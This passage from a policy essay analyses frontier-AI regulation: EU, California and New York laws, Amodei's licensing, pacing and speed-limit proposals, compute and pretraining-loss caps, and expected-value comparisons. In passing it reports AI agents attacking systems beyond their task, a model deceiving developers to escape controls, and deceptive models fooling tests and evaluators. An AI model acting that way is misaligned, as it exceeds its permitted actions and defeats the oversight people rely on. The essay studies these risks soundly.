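69 × (1 − *e*) − 1000 × *e* > 19, or *e* < about 4.7 percent.

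Experiments on today's models probably meet that condition, and researchers can learn a good deal from them. The dispute is about experiments on much more capable systems, where people disagree about the chance of losing control.

A ban could exempt a few supervised laboratories, and the MIRI researchers list a cautious, globally monitored project among their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Ball objected that this would give one approved group a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. He feared tyranny more than losing a race to China, and thought licensing could also make tyranny more likely.

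## Testing, licensing and speed limits, and the rules behind them

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but none goes as far as the licensing system Ball feared. The laws mainly require developers to assess their models, publish the results and report serious incidents. In 2026 Amodei and others proposed stronger measures, though still short of a halt.

### Laws in Europe, California and New York

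The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose models pose a "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the most capable general-purpose models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

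Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies that sign it commit to stating how much risk they will accept and using that limit to decide whether to develop, sell or use a model. The limit is similar to the MIRI researchers' refusal to accept a 10 percent chance of extinction, except that each company sets its own.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The rules apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based, but they don't stop a company from building and using a dangerous model outside the EU.

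The state law *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

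The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a report when they release a new model, but the state can't block the release. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and thresholds as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts before they operate in the state. This is a registration requirement rather than a licensing one, because developers don't have to show that their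 models are safe.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as California |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Power to stop a release on safety grounds | The Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | None |

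Lawmakers in both states first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and prohibited their release if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's original act had a similar prohibition, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced much of the act's text with text from the law California later enacted, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the amended act lists no such prohibition.

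Even that prohibition would not have been a worst-case rule. A well-known test in American negligence law judges whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. In the common example, with probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 percent, choosing Pause instead of License gives up 60 points in Easy and 40 in Hard, an expected burden of 0.60 × 60 + 0.35 × 40 = 50. It avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 1000 = 50. The negligence test therefore has the same 5 percent threshold as expected value.

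SB 53's opening findings also call for policies that "balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". But the law does more to inform a later decision than to make one. For example, developers must report a model that, outside a test, deceives them to escape their controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if it has harmed nobody. Such a report could give a government the warning it needs before it acts. The duty to report actual harm is much less useful against extinction, because nobody would survive to report it.

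### Approving AI models like aircraft

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the US government block or reverse the release of AI models that pose an unacceptable risk. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because aircraft are also useful machines that can kill many people if badly made. Independent testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make such tests mandatory.

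This is both licensing and a form of catastrophe-triggered precaution. The harm is one of the four dangers, the evidence is a test result, and the action is to keep the model off the market.

Aviation also shows the limits of testing. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, and regulators grounded it in 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people. If regulators approved an AI system that then caused human extinction, nobody could correct the mistake.

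Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need stricter measures. But he doesn't want them to adopt those measures before the danger is clearer, because rules written too early often miss the real risks. Anthropic found this with its own voluntary rules. He says a company following a fixed list of requirements can easily spend 95 percent of its effort on items that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

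For that reason Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025. Amodei thinks the evidence changed in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities could threaten banks and infrastructure. Adding requirements as evidence arrives is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend, and both approaches depend on getting a warning in time.

Some critics of precaution would ask for more evidence first. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should let people experiment with new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise. He allows an exception when there is a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, but warns that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, best-case scenarios will never happen.

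This approach suits harms that people can correct, and it avoids the wasted effort Amodei describes. Thierer's exception makes the dispute over frontier AI largely about whether anyone has made a compelling case. Mythos is good evidence for rules about hacking. The case for rules about loss of control is weaker, since Amodei himself describes it as a danger that may soon follow.

### From testing models to slowing them down

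Testing alone doesn't slow development if every model passes. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted tools to slow it directly. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed.

The employees' main argument is that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Suppose two companies would each gain 10 if both slowed down and 4 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 12 and the other would gain 1. Slowing down is a dominated option, meaning that each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Maximin, minimax regret and expected value therefore all select racing, and both companies end up with 4 instead of 10. A rule that bound both companies would solve this problem, but more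 cautious executives wouldn't.

The statement leaves open when anyone should use the tools. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed it but commented that pacing works only if it is international and could make things worse if done badly. Building the tools first therefore fits the irreversible-harm principle.

By September Amodei wanted to start slowing down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

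He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with roughly the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying dangerous AI with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, since current models are much more informative. Like Bostrom's case for a late pause, this argument depends on how much people would learn during a delay, and it supports a delay on expected-value grounds, without a special rule for worst cases.

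In November Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit:** companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones.
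- **Pacing the frontier:** development would move at a rate that let safety work keep up.

The November plan would also let the government block a model's training and internal use, while the June plan covered only its release. This partly answers Barnett's objection that a check before release may come too late. But officials would have to judge a model before it was finished. Lifland supports the power, even though risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed judgements, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

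Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but adds that liability alone is not enough.

### How much time the speed limit would buy

Anthropic adopted a shorter version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the blogger Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

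The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If every company followed the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, fully automated AI research would arrive about two weeks later, or about two months later if the wait were 60 to 90 days.

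Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

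These results aren't independent, and AI progress may not follow the model. But if they are roughly right, the proposed speed limit would add much less time than Amodei's extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would need a wait of about 174 days. The actual figure would probably be higher, because the delay grows less than proportionally between the 14-day and 60-day estimates.

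A simple calculation shows how much safety these delays might provide. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a fixed fraction each year:

| Measure | Delay | Risk if research cuts it by 10% a year | Risk if research cuts it by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2.5 days | 19.99% | 19.9% |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 19.8% | 18.6% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 19.3% | 15.7% |
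| Amodei's upper figure | 2 years | 16.2% | 5% |

Critics find these steps far too small for the danger Amodei describes. In September, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 when the driver should stop. After seeing the 14-day commitment, he raised the reduced speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

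Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices, a strategy that works best if Anthropic leads the industry. Mowshowitz objects that staying in the lead also pushes competitors to build superintelligence faster. Lifland thinks that very low risk would require many years of slower progress and, because the American lead over China is shorter than that, probably an international agreement.

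Even a small delay can be worthwhile under expected value, although the critics are right that these delays leave most of the danger in place. With a 20 percent risk of extinction that falls by a tenth each year, one day of delay prevents about 460,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. About 170,000 people die each day, so the delay prevents more deaths than it causes even if a safe superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, a day of delay prevents about 44,000 expected deaths and is no longer worthwhile on the same assumption. As with Bostrom's longer delays, the result depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

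### Caps on computing power

Inspectors can check compliance with a cap on computing power without judging whether a model is safe. To protect against the worst case, the cap must be below the lowest amount of computing power that could credibly produce a dangerous model.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. A cap at 10²⁶ would therefore not have restricted most of them. LessWrong user backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), called the figure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

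The two state laws use the same number to define a frontier model. If they count operations as Anthropic does, developers could release models like these without the report that a frontier model requires. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of these models.

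Any fixed cap also becomes weaker as algorithms improve. At the recent rate, a dangerous model that requires 10²⁷ operations today would need less than 10²⁶ in just over two years. If dangerous models can be built under the cap, its worst payoff in the common example is −1000, the same as for Proceed. The two draft treaties partly avoid this problem by setting a lower limit and restricting research, but those measures come close to a full halt.

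In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and the company uses much of the freed computing power to serve customers. Each company would log everything its chips do, sort the work into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen think strong audits could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat by mislabelling research or using chips elsewhere.

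This cap would still apply if algorithms improved, because it limits the research that produces such improvements. But the limit is a share of a company's computing power, and companies keep buying chips. Once a company had 3.3 times as much computing power, 20 percent of the new total would equal the original 66 percent. Regulators would have to keep lowering the share to hold research at the reduced level.

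Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words),

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, which is another conditional pause.

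Loss measures the result of pretraining, so a company couldn't get round the limit with a more efficient algorithm. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay above the agreed loss and still make a model much more dangerous.

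### Whether AI companies should set the pace

Anthropic's proposals also raise the question of who should decide how fast AI develops. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. At the time, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had been profitable for two quarters and was preparing to go public.

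A company can honestly favour too little caution, because bankruptcy limits its losses. Suppose a company receives a tenth of the gains in the common example and loses at most 20 points in a disaster that kills many millions of people. With the chance of Hard at 35 percent, the company does better under License than under Pause until the chance of Very hard reaches about 20 percent. For society, that threshold is 5 percent. The gap between the two thresholds would be smaller if the disaster were extinction, since the company's owners and staff would die too.

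Karpf's objection applies most directly to voluntary measures, which a company can later abandon. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay, so investors don't seem to have expected either to be very costly. The objection is weaker against Amodei's proposed laws, which would give the government power to block Anthropic's own models. Lawmakers would still have reason to get independent advice on the details, since a limit on everyone's speed could also protect the leading company's position.

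### Several imperfect safeguards together

Under any of these laws or proposals, a sufficiently deceptive model could pass its tests, or a company could build a dangerous model below the threshold. Strict maximin therefore gives no reason to prefer these measures to Proceed, as with License. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. He wants to make it very small while keeping AI's benefits and staying ahead of authoritarian states. This is an argument about expected value, even when he calls the dangers catastrophic.

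Incident reports and embedded evaluators can be defended as robust measures. They cost relatively little and would help in many scenarios, so even people who disagree about how likely those scenarios are could accept them. A power to block training is harder to defend this way because it could be very expensive if officials used it wrongly.

Combining safeguards can also make the case for licensing much stronger. Suppose the chances of Easy, Hard and Very hard are 55, 35 and 10 percent. License then has an expected value of −35 and Pause has 18. Suppose the government adds three safeguards to licensing, such as better tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period. In Very hard, each has a 50 percent chance of revealing the danger in time for the government to stop it, which gives a payoff of 0. If the safeguards fail independently, all three miss the danger one time in eight, and the expected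 value of License rises to 65 − 0.125 × 100 = 52.5.

But a model that can fool its testers may fool the evaluators too, and a waiting period doesn't help if nobody notices anything wrong. If the three safeguards always fail together, they are no better than one, and licensing has an expected value of 15, slightly less than Pause. A government that prefers licensing to a pause at these odds therefore needs safeguards that fail for different reasons, not just more tests of the same kind.
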